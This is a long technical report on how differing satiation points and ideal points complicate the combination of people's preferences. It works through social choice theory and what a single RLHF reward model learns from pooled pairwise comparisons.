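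### Diminishing returns from life satisfaction itself

The UK Treasury's guidance assumes that each point on a life satisfaction scale is worth the same, which even a perfect measure of life satisfaction would not establish. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, using 300 people chosen to reflect the UK population by age, sex and political party.

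Participants read about five invented people and rated each one's life satisfaction, which let the researchers check how each participant used the scale. Person A loves her job, spends a lot of time with family and friends and exercises almost daily, while person E is too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings from A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

Participants then chose between a certain life and a gamble, such as life C for sure against a chance of B or D. The chance of the worse life started at one in two and fell in steps to as little as one in a million, until the participant accepted. If she is indifferent when the chance of D is p, then

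u(C) = p × u(D) + (1 − p) × u(B).

Rearranging this shows that rising from D to C is worth (1 − p)/p times as much to her as rising from C to B. Some gambles involved a medical decision about her own life. In others, she chose a policy for society without knowing whether she would gain or lose.

In each gamble between neighbouring lives (leaving out death), the median participant refused a 50% chance of the worse life for herself but accepted a 20% chance. Cooper and colleagues place her indifference point between those odds, which makes the lower step worth about 2.2 times the higher one. In choices for society, the median ratio was 6.1. For someone with the median ratio at every step, rising from B to A would be worth about a tenth as much as rising from E to D in personal choices, and less than 1/200 as much in choices for society. Both curves show diminishing returns, but the one for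 society is almost flat at the top.

The exact figures are less certain than the direction. Because the odds fell in large steps, the personal ratio of 2.2 could be from 1 to 4 and the social ratio of 6.1 from 4 to 9. Answers to gambles also reflect attitudes to risk as well as the value of each life, and people may give small probabilities too much weight. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, participants would consider as good as the UK's actual distribution, whose mean was 7.45. This level was 0.46 to 1.76 points below the mean, depending on the method, and 0.30 to 0.74 points below after a correction for overweighted probabilities.

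Political views did not predict any of this. When gambles with death are left out, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality, and the correlation between aversion to inequality and political alignment was −0.05. A sample of this size cannot rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. Individuals differed far more than political groups did, with the middle half of participants having ratios between 1.8 and 13.7 when choosing for society and between 1.2 and 4.0 when choosing for themselves. Sorting people by party would therefore be a poor way to form groups with similar curves.

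The study may also have removed some evidence of ideal points. A few participants rated a seemingly better life below a worse one, and in the pilot some had explained that they needed challenge rather than a "perfect life". Cooper and colleagues discarded such answers as misunderstandings of what life satisfaction measures. But more career success or social contact might have made life worse for some of these people.

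### How much of a trait people want from a chatbot

Researchers seem to have done little to measure groups' satiation points for chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues analysed disagreements over detail, and OpenAI decided to add a warmth setting. Both suggest that people want different amounts of detail and warmth, but neither shows how much is enough, or for whom.

Satiation is in some ways easier to study with chatbot answers than with income. A researcher cannot easily assign people incomes of $50,000 and $200,000, but she can write several versions of an answer that differ only in warmth and show them to people at random. Each person can compare many versions, including some warmer than they want. Direct comparisons also avoid the ceiling of a rating scale, since people who would give two answers the top rating can still say which they prefer.

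The main difficulty is the number of judgements needed. In the earlier example, a reader with diminishing returns picks the more detailed answer 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a reader on a plateau. A researcher would need about 380 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. No reader will have the patience to make 380 comparisons for each trait, so the researcher has to combine readers she believes have similar satiation points. If she combines the wrong people, the average may hide their plateaus, as it can for income.

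Ideal points are much easier to find than satiation points. In the same example, a reader past her ideal point rarely picks the more detailed answer. If both readers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, ten comparisons would distinguish her from a reader with diminishing returns about 98% of the time. A developer could identify individual readers who dislike extra detail from a short test, but would need other information, such as how readers use the system, to group those who merely stop caring about extra detail.

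## Combining groups whose satiation points are known

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and learn every group's utility function exactly, so that the table of three answers describes the groups completely. A developer who could tell the groups apart would give answer X to group 1, Y to group 2 and Z to group 3. A developer who must give everyone the same answer still needs a rule for combining the groups' utilities. In what follows, the three groups are equally large.

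### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities up in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined a planner who chooses for everybody, sometimes between lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on known probabilities. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of her utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
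2. The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a social utility function.
3. If everyone considers one lottery at least as good as another, the planner does too. If somebody also strictly prefers it, so does the planner.

It follows that the social utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

with positive weights.

A case with two people shows why. Answer A has utility 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, answer B has utility 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and answer C has utility 0.5 for each. Tossing a coin between A and B gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C, and the planner must be too. Since she ranks lotteries by expected utility, W for C must be halfway between W for A and W for B. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of every pair of options, and only a weighted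 sum always meets this requirement. A planner who looked only at the worse-off person would violate it, because she would score C at 0.5 and both A and B at 0.

The theorem allows satiation in each person's utility but, as Pitis explains, if the individual and social utilities all follow expected utility, any function the planner applies to the individual utilities before adding them must be linear. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the weighted sum still holds approximately when the planner nearly respects unanimity, the third premise.

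### Whether the utilities measure well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Suppose a woman is indifferent between four hours of rest for certain and an even chance of ten hours or none. If no rest has a utility of 0 and ten hours a utility of 1, four hours must have a utility of 0.5. This could be because rest has diminishing returns, so that four hours do her half as much good as ten, or because every hour does her the same good and she dislikes risk.

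The two explanations have different consequences for a planner caring for two such women. If the planner adds their utilities, giving one woman ten hours and the other none is as good as giving each four hours, because both divisions total 1. But if every hour does the same good, the unequal division produces ten hours' worth of well-being and the equal one only eight, so the planner would not be maximising total well-being.

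Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen was recommending a "camouflage operation", in which a planner adds up these utilities but refuses to call them welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concedes that this reply missed Sen's point but offers Harsanyi a better defence. A cube "twice as big" as another might have twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "twice as much well-being" was just as unclear before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it a precise meaning.

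Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) answer Sen by also assuming that a social observer already ranks certain outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. Greaves objects that this presupposes a separate scale of well-being, which is the point in dispute.

Greaves's defence seems weaker where researchers have measured well-being another way. Participants in Cooper and colleagues' study rated the five invented lives at equal intervals of life satisfaction, but in gambles they treated a lower step as worth about 2.2 times the step above it. Anyone who thinks the ratings measure well-being must conclude that the gambles measure something else as well.

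### Fair lotteries and disagreements about chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the planner follows expected utility. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his objection with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally. The outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, so under expected utility a coin toss is as good as giving it to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

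The philosopher John Broome replied by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it by decree, and if it is also better, a planner who follows expected utility can prefer the draw. Bradley and Stefánsson accepted part of this, but pointed out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes or whether that is possible without contradiction. They examined which theories of attitudes to risk could justify the coin toss. The most successful was their own, in which people can value a chance for its own sake.

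Diamond's objection matters less when a system answers the same people many times. The system can alternate between two equally good answers, which gives each group its favourite about half the time.

Harsanyi's premises cause a different problem when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose a bet transfers 1 unit of utility from the loser to the winner, and arranging it reduces each person's utility by 0.1. If both people are 90% sure of winning, each expects to gain 0.7, so the planner has to approve the bet even though it is certain to reduce their total utility by 0.2.

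Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider some probabilities more plausible than others without committing to one. If their tastes vary enough, a planner who respects unanimity must give someone zero weight unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. Even a slight disagreement is enough to force this. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's prospects with the planner's own probabilities, which avoids the problem but overrides what people believe. People are more likely to disagree in this way about economic policy than about two finished answers, although readers may also disagree about whether an answer is correct.

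### The missing weights

The three premises together do not determine the weights. In the three-answer example, any answer can rank first, depending on the weights.

| Weights on groups 1, 2 and 3 | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.33 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.65 |
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.78 | 2.10 | 2.81 |

With equal weights, X has the highest average utility. Y overtakes X when group 2 has more than about 1.64 times the weight of each other group, and Z comes first when group 3 has more than six times the weight of each other group. All three rows satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

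Equal weights don't solve the problem unless the groups already share a scale. Expected utility fixes a person's utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point, so group 2's utilities could all be doubled and still represent the same preferences. But doubling them affects the average in the same way as doubling the group's weight. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi and concludes that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

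*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2016) reconstructs Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's preferences and circumstances. If the observer follows expected utility theory, she ranks options by the unweighted average of everyone's utilities.

But the observer has to judge whether being a member of group 1 who gets X is better than being a member of group 3 who gets Z, so she already needs a way to compare people. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can imagine another person's preferences completely enough to do this. They also note that if observers may choose their own probabilities of being each person, different observers will arrive at different weights.

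Another way to get a common scale is to construct one from the options. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and add the condition that exchanging people's preferences must not change the planner's ranking. They also limit the information about other options that the planner may use. They derive an equal-weight sum in which each person's worst option counts as 0 and her best as 1. In one version, these are the worst and best of the options on offer, and in the other, of all possible options. The two versions disagree about the example:

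| Options that set the scale | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z only | 1.75 | 1.53 | 1.09 |
| All answers with 0 to 3 units of each component | 1.68 | 1.85 | 1.32 |

Satiation explains why Y wins in the second row. An answer with 3 units of each component is worth 6.3 to group 3 but only 2.1 to group 2, which has had enough after 1 unit of each. Putting both groups' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore makes a unit of utility count three times as much for group 2 as for group 3. In general, this method gives more weight to people who satiate early. It drops the example's assumption that a unit of utility means the same to everybody, though it may seem fair if the aim is to give everyone an equal say.

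### How satiation makes a majority go in circles

Majority voting needs neither weights nor a common scale, because it uses only each group's ranking. But groups 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, groups 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and groups 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

The groups differ only in their satiation points, so those differences cause the cycle. If all three had the same satiation points, they would rank the answers identically. Each group's own ranking is consistent, so pooled judgements can form a cycle even when nobody is confused.

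In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If people vote between X and Y first, and then between the winner and Z, Z wins. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with X and Z leads to Y.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, it must make one person a dictator.

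Peitler and Schlag question the restriction on information, using an example from the economist David Pearce. Four kindergarten children would get 1,001 toys each under one option and 1,000 under another, but the first option leaves a fifth child to die of an illness that the second would cure. The majority prefers the first option. A planner who sees only how each child ranks the two options cannot tell that the four have almost nothing at stake.

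The vote between Z and X has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Z wins, even though X is clearly better on a common scale. Compared with X, Z gives group 2 only 0.1 more and group 3 only 0.3 more, while group 1 loses 1.9.

### Why a single component causes less trouble

In *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948), the economist Duncan Black found a condition that rules out cycles. If an odd number of people vote on the amount of one component, and each has an ideal point, the median ideal point beats every other amount. For example, if three readers' ideal points for detail are 1, 2 and 5 units, the readers at 1 and 2 vote for 2 units over anything higher, and those at 2 and 5 vote for 2 over anything lower.

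Maximizing average utility gives a different compromise. With the quadratic formula u(x) = −(x − s)² and equal weights, average utility peaks at the mean of the ideal points, which is 2.67 here. If the third reader wanted 50 units instead of 5, the mean would rise to 17.67. The vote would still choose the median, 2, because unlike average utility, it doesn't depend on how far the result is from each reader's ideal point.

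Plateaus cause no conflict over a single component. A reader who has had enough detail is indifferent to more, so the developer can satisfy everyone by supplying the amount the most demanding reader wants. The three-answer example has a conflict because no answer has plenty of both components. An answer with 3 units of each would be at least as good for every group as X, Y or Z. In practice, a limit on length or readers' patience usually forces a trade-off between the components.

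Black's result depends on the options lying along a line. Charles Plott showed in *A Notion of Equilibrium and its Possibility Under Majority Rule* (1967) that a majority winner rarely exists when there are two or more components. If utilities are smooth and an odd number of voters have different ideal points, the winner must be one voter's ideal point. The other voters must also form pairs whose members want to move away from that point in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one voter's ideal point can break this pairing and leave no majority winner.

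Suppose three readers have ideal points X, Y and Z, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to her ideal in detail and warmth. Plott's condition requires the three points to lie on a straight line, but Y is off the line between X and Z. In a majority vote, Y loses to an answer with 1.5 units of both detail and warmth, which the readers at X and Z prefer. That answer loses to one with 1.5 units of detail and 1 of warmth, which the readers at X and Y prefer. The new answer then loses to Y, which the readers at Y and Z prefer.

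Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when preferences depend on distance in this way and no option beats or ties with all the others, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. A chairman who chose the proposals carefully could lead the readers to an answer that all of them dislike, even if they all voted sincerely and never changed their minds.

### When a population behaves like one consumer

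Economists often avoid the problem of combining people by treating a whole population as a single consumer who spends its total income. W. M. Gorman worked out when this is legitimate in *Community Preference Fields* (1953). At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra unit of income in the same way, whatever their income. Person i's purchases of a good then have the form

xᵢ = aᵢ + b × mᵢ,

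where mᵢ is her income. The amount aᵢ can differ between people, but b has to be the same for all of them. Adding up the purchases gives a total that depends on total income and not on who has it.

This condition fails when satiation points differ. Suppose two groups each value a unit of books at 1 and a unit of food at 2 until they have enough food. Both goods cost 1 per unit. Group A has enough food at 2 units and group B at 6. Each group buys food until it has enough and spends the rest of its income on books. The table shows three ways to divide a total income of 8 between them.

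| Income of group A | Income of group B | Total food | Total books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Prices and total income stay the same, so a single consumer would have no reason to change her purchases. Total purchases change because group A spends an extra unit of income on books, while group B still spends it on food. An economist who fitted one utility function to the first row would predict the other two rows wrongly.

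The condition can still hold over a limited range. If both groups always have incomes above 6, each has enough food and spends any extra income on books. Together they buy 8 units of food however they divide the money, so they can be treated as one consumer. The same is true when both incomes are below 2, because both groups then spend everything on food. The condition fails when some people have reached their satiation points and others have not.

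### Rules that favour the worst-off

A planner may reject the average because it lets large gains for some groups outweigh hardship for others. The philosopher John Rawls rejected Harsanyi's use of equal probabilities behind a "veil of ignorance" and defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option that is best for whoever is worst off. The worst-off group gets 1 from X, 2.1 from Y and 1.1 from Z, so the maximin choice is Y.

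The Nash product, which comes from the theory of bargaining, multiplies the groups' utilities instead of adding them. It also picks Y, with a product of 9.26 against 9 for X and 3.99 for Z. The sum, the Nash product and maximin all belong to one family of formulas for positive utilities:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where α measures aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, letting it approach 1 gives the ranking of the Nash product, and letting it grow without limit gives maximin. In the example, Y overtakes X at an α of about 0.93.

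Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for every group. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings, $203 to $153, but the equal one has the larger Nash product. When the sum and the Nash product ranked proposals differently, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger Nash product.

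This is weaker evidence against adding utilities than it seems. The researchers added and multiplied the savings themselves, but participants may have thought that the second $50 does a person less good than the first. Someone who thinks so can prefer the equal proposal while maximising total well-being. As Moore and colleagues note, the Nash product ranks options exactly as a sum of logarithms does. The study therefore can't separate a dislike of inequality from a belief that people satiate. Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which participants preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off.

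Each rule needs different information about the groups. The table shows which changes in how somebody measures one group's utilities can alter the choice.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | X | No effect | Can change it |
| Nash product | Y | Can change it | No effect |
| Maximin | Y | Can change it | Can change it |

The column about adding a constant matters most when a developer learns rewards from comparisons. Since comparisons don't determine a reward's absolute level, the developer could add 2 to all of group 2's utilities without contradicting any data. X would then be worth 3 to every group, and both maximin and the Nash product would switch from Y to X. Every answer's average utility would rise by 0.67, so the ranking by average utility wouldn't change.

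Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that this weakness is general. They consider rules that score an answer by applying a function f to the list r of the groups' utilities for it, and they require the ranking to stay the same whatever constants anyone adds to the groups' utilities. If the possible answers are varied enough, they argue, the difference between two scores can depend only on the differences between the groups' utilities:

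f(r₂) − f(r₁) = ψ(r₂ − r₁).

It follows that ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) + ψ(b) for any two lists a and b. A continuous function with this property has to be linear, so f is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. (Strictly speaking, an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, also keeps the ranking the same, but it ranks the answers just as the weighted sum does.)

This is Harsanyi's formula again, derived without any premise about how a planner should treat lotteries. The result shows that comparisons alone don't contain the information needed to apply maximin or the Nash product, but it doesn't show that either rule is unfair.

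The result also leaves the weights unspecified, as Harsanyi's does. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But the unit of utility in the Bradley–Terry model depends on how consistently people choose. If members of group 2 chose more carefully than everyone else, and their fitted utilities doubled as a result, an average with equal weights would pick Y instead of X. The group would gain influence by being careful, even though its members cared no more about the answers.

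The proof doesn't cover rules that use more than an answer's own utilities. Shirali and colleagues give the example of the Borda count, which also depends on the alternatives. A developer can similarly keep using maximin by measuring each group's gain over a fixed reference answer, which cancels any constant added to the group's utility. She still has to choose the reference, which can change the result. If the reference is an answer with no detail or warmth, maximin picks Y. If it is the system's current answer, and that answer has 2.5 units of detail and no warmth, maximin picks X, because Y would leave groups 1 and 3 worse off by 0.4 while X would leave nobody worse off.

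## What one reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Every rule in the last section takes the groups' utilities as input. But a developer training a chatbot usually has only pooled comparisons, and fits one Bradley–Terry model to them as if a single person had made every choice. This can fail even when each reader's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Two groups that one reward cannot fit

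Suppose readers compare answers with 1, 2 and 3 units of detail, and see each pair equally often. Half the readers, group A, have enough at 1 unit, and the rest, group B, have enough at 3. Each unit adds 2 to a reader's utility until they have enough. The table shows how often readers choose the more detailed answer.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Pooled | Best single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
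| 2 units against 1 | 50% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| 3 units against 2 | 50% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| 3 units against 1 | 50% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 77.9% |

A Bradley–Terry model predicts 69.0% when the reward difference is 0.80. To match the first two rows, it must therefore put 3 units 1.60 above 1 unit and predict 83.3% for the third row, where the pooled figure is 74.1%. A model that matches the third row has steps of 0.53 per unit and predicts 62.8% for the other two. The best compromise has steps of 0.63 and misses every row by about 4 percentage points.

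The cause is group A's plateau, where members are equally likely to choose either answer however much extra detail one has. The more detailed answer can therefore never win more than 75% of pooled comparisons. But in a Bradley–Terry model, the reward differences between successive levels of detail add up, so the predicted share climbs towards 100%. More comparisons would not help, because the pooled percentages are already exact.

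### When a single reward fits

Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. Write P(a, b) for the chance that people prefer a to b. If one reward lies behind all the choices, any three answers satisfy

P(a, b) × P(b, c) × P(c, a) = P(a, c) × P(c, b) × P(b, a).

Each side multiplies the probabilities of three comparisons, going round the answers in opposite directions. Under a single reward model the two products are equal, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the differences cancel. Pooled comparisons can break this equality. With 1, 2 and 3 units of detail as a, b and c, the left side is 0.071 and the right side is 0.123. The gap can be tiny, as in the proof's example, where two groups have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 for three answers and the products are 0.0478 and 0.0491.

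An exact condition comes from Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A single reward can reproduce the pooled choices if and only if each answer has a positive number h such that, for every pair people compare,

P(a, b) / P(b, a) = h(a) / h(b).

The reward is then the logarithm of h. In the example, the odds are 2.23 for each single step, so the odds for 3 units against 1 would have to be 4.97, but they are 2.86.

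Only the pairs that people compare affect the fit. If nobody compared 3 units with 1, steps of 0.80 would fit perfectly, and the data would not show that the model's prediction of 83.3% for that pair is wrong. The condition also applies to each prompt separately. In the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier, each conversation has only two candidate replies, so a flexible enough reward function could fit any pattern of choices. Misfit then arises only when the model has to generalize from one conversation to another.

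A good fit is not evidence that readers agree. Pukdee and colleagues show that one reward always fits if the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources, such as a strong model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. In that case, the fitted reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's, so it doesn't depend on the readers' satiation points.

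When no reward fits exactly, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the usual training loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the predicted choice probabilities describe the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often people compare it. In a simulation with 16 items and 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed a Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The rewards came close to their targets in both cases, so the remaining error came from the model's form.

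### Whether the groups can be separated afterwards

The pooled choices may still contain enough information to recover each group's utilities. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if exactly two Bradley–Terry groups compare at least five items, the pooled probabilities almost always determine both groups' utilities, up to a constant for each group. In such cases the problem comes from fitting one reward to both groups, not from lacking labels for who belongs to which group.

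The theorem's "almost always" allows exceptions in a set of utilities with zero volume, and plateaus may fall in that set. A group that has had enough gives several answers exactly the same utility, and combinations with such ties have zero volume among all possible combinations. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery for them, but it doesn't show that recovery fails either.

The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with finite data, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. One of their proofs in effect adds satiated readers. Suppose 99% of a population becomes indifferent while the remaining 1% cares a hundred times as much as before. Average utility stays the same, but the pooled choices move close to 50% for every pair. Making the group that still cares smaller, and its preferences proportionally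 stronger, brings the choices as close to 50% as one likes, so no fixed number of comparisons is always enough.

### Why the fitted order is the Borda count

An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count if the reward function can take any form, people compare all pairs equally often, and there is unlimited data.

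The proof rests on what happens at the best fit. If the model predicted too few wins for an answer in total, raising its reward would improve the fit. If it predicted too many, lowering it would. So for every answer a, the predicted and observed totals must match:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a, c),

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, r is the fitted reward and the sums run over all answers c. Counting a comparison of a with itself as half a win on both sides changes nothing. The left side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher total on the right must have a higher reward. In the example, the totals for 3 units of detail are 0.652 + 0.779 and 0.690 + 0.741, both 1.431 without the half win.

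Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They also allow some answers to appear more often than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an option at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so average utility rises steadily from 0 to 1. At 0.8, however, the Borda count drops from 0.9 to 0.45, because half the population ranks options from 0.8 upwards last. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility.

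For the three answers X, Y and Z and their three groups, the Borda count happens to agree with average utility. If every reader chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the counts are 57.4% for X, 50.4% for Y and 42.3% for Z. The agreement depends on readers sometimes picking the answer with the lower utility for them. If they always picked the one with the higher utility, the majority cycle would give each answer one win and one loss, both by two to one, and a single reward model would score all three the same. Groups 2 and 3 prefer Z to X only slightly, so they often pick X, and the model learns from these apparent errors how small the difference in utility is for them.

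### When nobody minds more

The fitted order is also right when the answers differ in one component and every group's utility rises to a plateau. If amount *a* is larger than amount *b*, no group is worse off with *a*. Against any third amount *c*, each group therefore chooses *a* at least as often as it would choose *b*, and in a direct comparison it chooses *a* over *b* at least half the time. Averaged over groups and alternatives, the Borda count of *a* is at least as high as that of *b*. If any group still gains from the larger amount, the count is strictly higher, so the reward ranks *a* above *b*, as average utility does.

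The same argument applies to several components when one answer has at least as much of each as another. It does not apply to trade-offs such as X against Y, where one answer has more detail and the other more warmth.

A separate theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantees that the reward model ranks options by average utility, but it rarely applies when people satiate. It requires people's departures from the average to be independent and to follow the same distribution for every option. Readers with different satiation points agree about short answers and diverge as answers get longer. In the two-group example, each group's utility is 0 away from the average at 1 unit of detail, 1 away at 2 units and 2 away at 3.

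The fitted reward can put responses in the correct order and still get the size of the differences between them wrong. In that example, average utility rises by 1 per unit of detail, while the fitted reward rises by 0.63. If RLHF uses a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the starting model, training on the fitted reward multiplies the odds of giving 3 units rather than 2 by 1.9. Training on average utility would multiply them by 2.7. Training on the fitted reward therefore moves the model in the right direction, but not far enough.

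### When more harms some readers

The fitted reward can even rank answers in the wrong order when people have ideal points instead of plateaus. Suppose a longer answer makes 60% of readers worse off by 2, because it takes them past their ideal point, and makes the other 40% better off by 6. The average gain is 1.2. But the first group chooses the longer answer 11.9% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time, so the longer answer wins only 47.1% of pooled comparisons. With two answers, this share is the Borda count, and the fitted reward favours the shorter answer.

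The formula that turns utility into choices levels off. A gain of 6 raises a reader's chance of choosing an answer by 50 percentage points from an even split, and a loss of 2 lowers it by 38. A preference three times as strong therefore has only 1.3 times the effect. Readers who gain 6 can't make up for this by exaggerating, because they already choose the longer answer almost every time.

When stakes are small, pooled choices come close to tracking the average advantage, because the chance of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to its advantage near an even split. If every gain and loss in the example were a tenth as large, the longer answer would win 52.8% of comparisons. At the original stakes, it would win 69.9% if the 60% had reached a plateau instead of passing an ideal point.

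A large majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority that is severely harmed. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of users prefer an answer by 0.5 units of utility, while the other 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5. The answer lowers average utility by 0.6, yet it wins 56% of comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more everyday example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to leave the grant out, which helps them a little and hurts low-income students a great deal. This result depends on the majority's mild dislike of the information. If the high-income students were indifferent to it and chose at random, the low-income students' choices would lead the chatbot to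 keep mentioning the grant.

The fitted reward can fail to put the option with the highest average first even when the majority prefers the higher-average option in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three options. P is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Q is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from P. R is worth 2 to everyone. If people choose without error, P beats both Q and R by 60% to 40%, and it has the highest average, 6 against 2.8 for Q and 2 for R. But Q beats R by 90% to 10%, so Q has a Borda count of 65% and P only 60%. The fitted reward puts Q first because Q beats R, the option with the lowest average, by a much wider margin than P does.

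Their experiment with real reward models pooled two standards of judgement rather than two groups of people. They trained one model on comparisons for helpfulness, one on comparisons for harmlessness and one on a mixture that didn't label which standard was used. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the mixed model in 25.1%. The researchers had deliberately made the standards hard to tell apart by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite standard, so the original dataset would probably have caused less confusion. Still, the experiment shows that a single reward can land between two standards on questions that one of them should decide.

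### A middle option that nobody strongly wants

The summarisation example from the start of the report shows a different kind of error. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally large groups:

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two, which each win half of their comparisons with each other. Against the long summary, for example, groups B and C each choose medium 73% of the time. Group A chooses it only 5% of the time, but that figure can't fall below zero however strongly the group prefers length. The fitted reward therefore ranks medium first.

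Medium's reward is only 0.013 above the others'. It would take about 190,000 comparisons of medium with long to have an 80% chance of detecting this lead at the usual significance level. Training on this reward with a penalty weight of 1 would raise medium's odds by about 1%, and a weaker penalty would raise them more.

Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion, a label that assumes average utility is the right standard. On the table's scale, medium is the only length that leaves no group with 0, so a planner who followed maximin would choose it too. But the Borda count doesn't favour compromises in general. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a case where it rejects one. The voters in that case are questions that a model can't tell apart, and the options are ways of answering them, but the arithmetic is the same for readers.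 For example, two voters might value option A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, while the third values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. C has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for A. If nobody makes mistakes, A still has the highest Borda count, because a ranking can't show that C is nearly as good as A for the first two voters.

### The choice of answers to compare

Average utility depends only on the people and the answer. The Borda count also depends on the alternatives, so two developers who ask the same readers about the same answers can get different rankings. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups:

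| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| K | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Suppose J and K appear equally often in the data. The fitted reward ranks K above J if L makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but J above K if L makes up 4%, and this would remain true with unlimited data. K beats J in only 50.2% of their comparisons, so their results against L can change the ranking, and J beats L more often than K does (57.5% against 52.0%).

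The ranking also depends on how consistently readers choose. When the three answers appear equally often, the fitted reward puts J above K. If readers were less careful, so that every difference in utility had half as much influence on their choices, K would come first, as it does by average utility. So more careful readers can move the fitted ranking further from the ranking by average utility.

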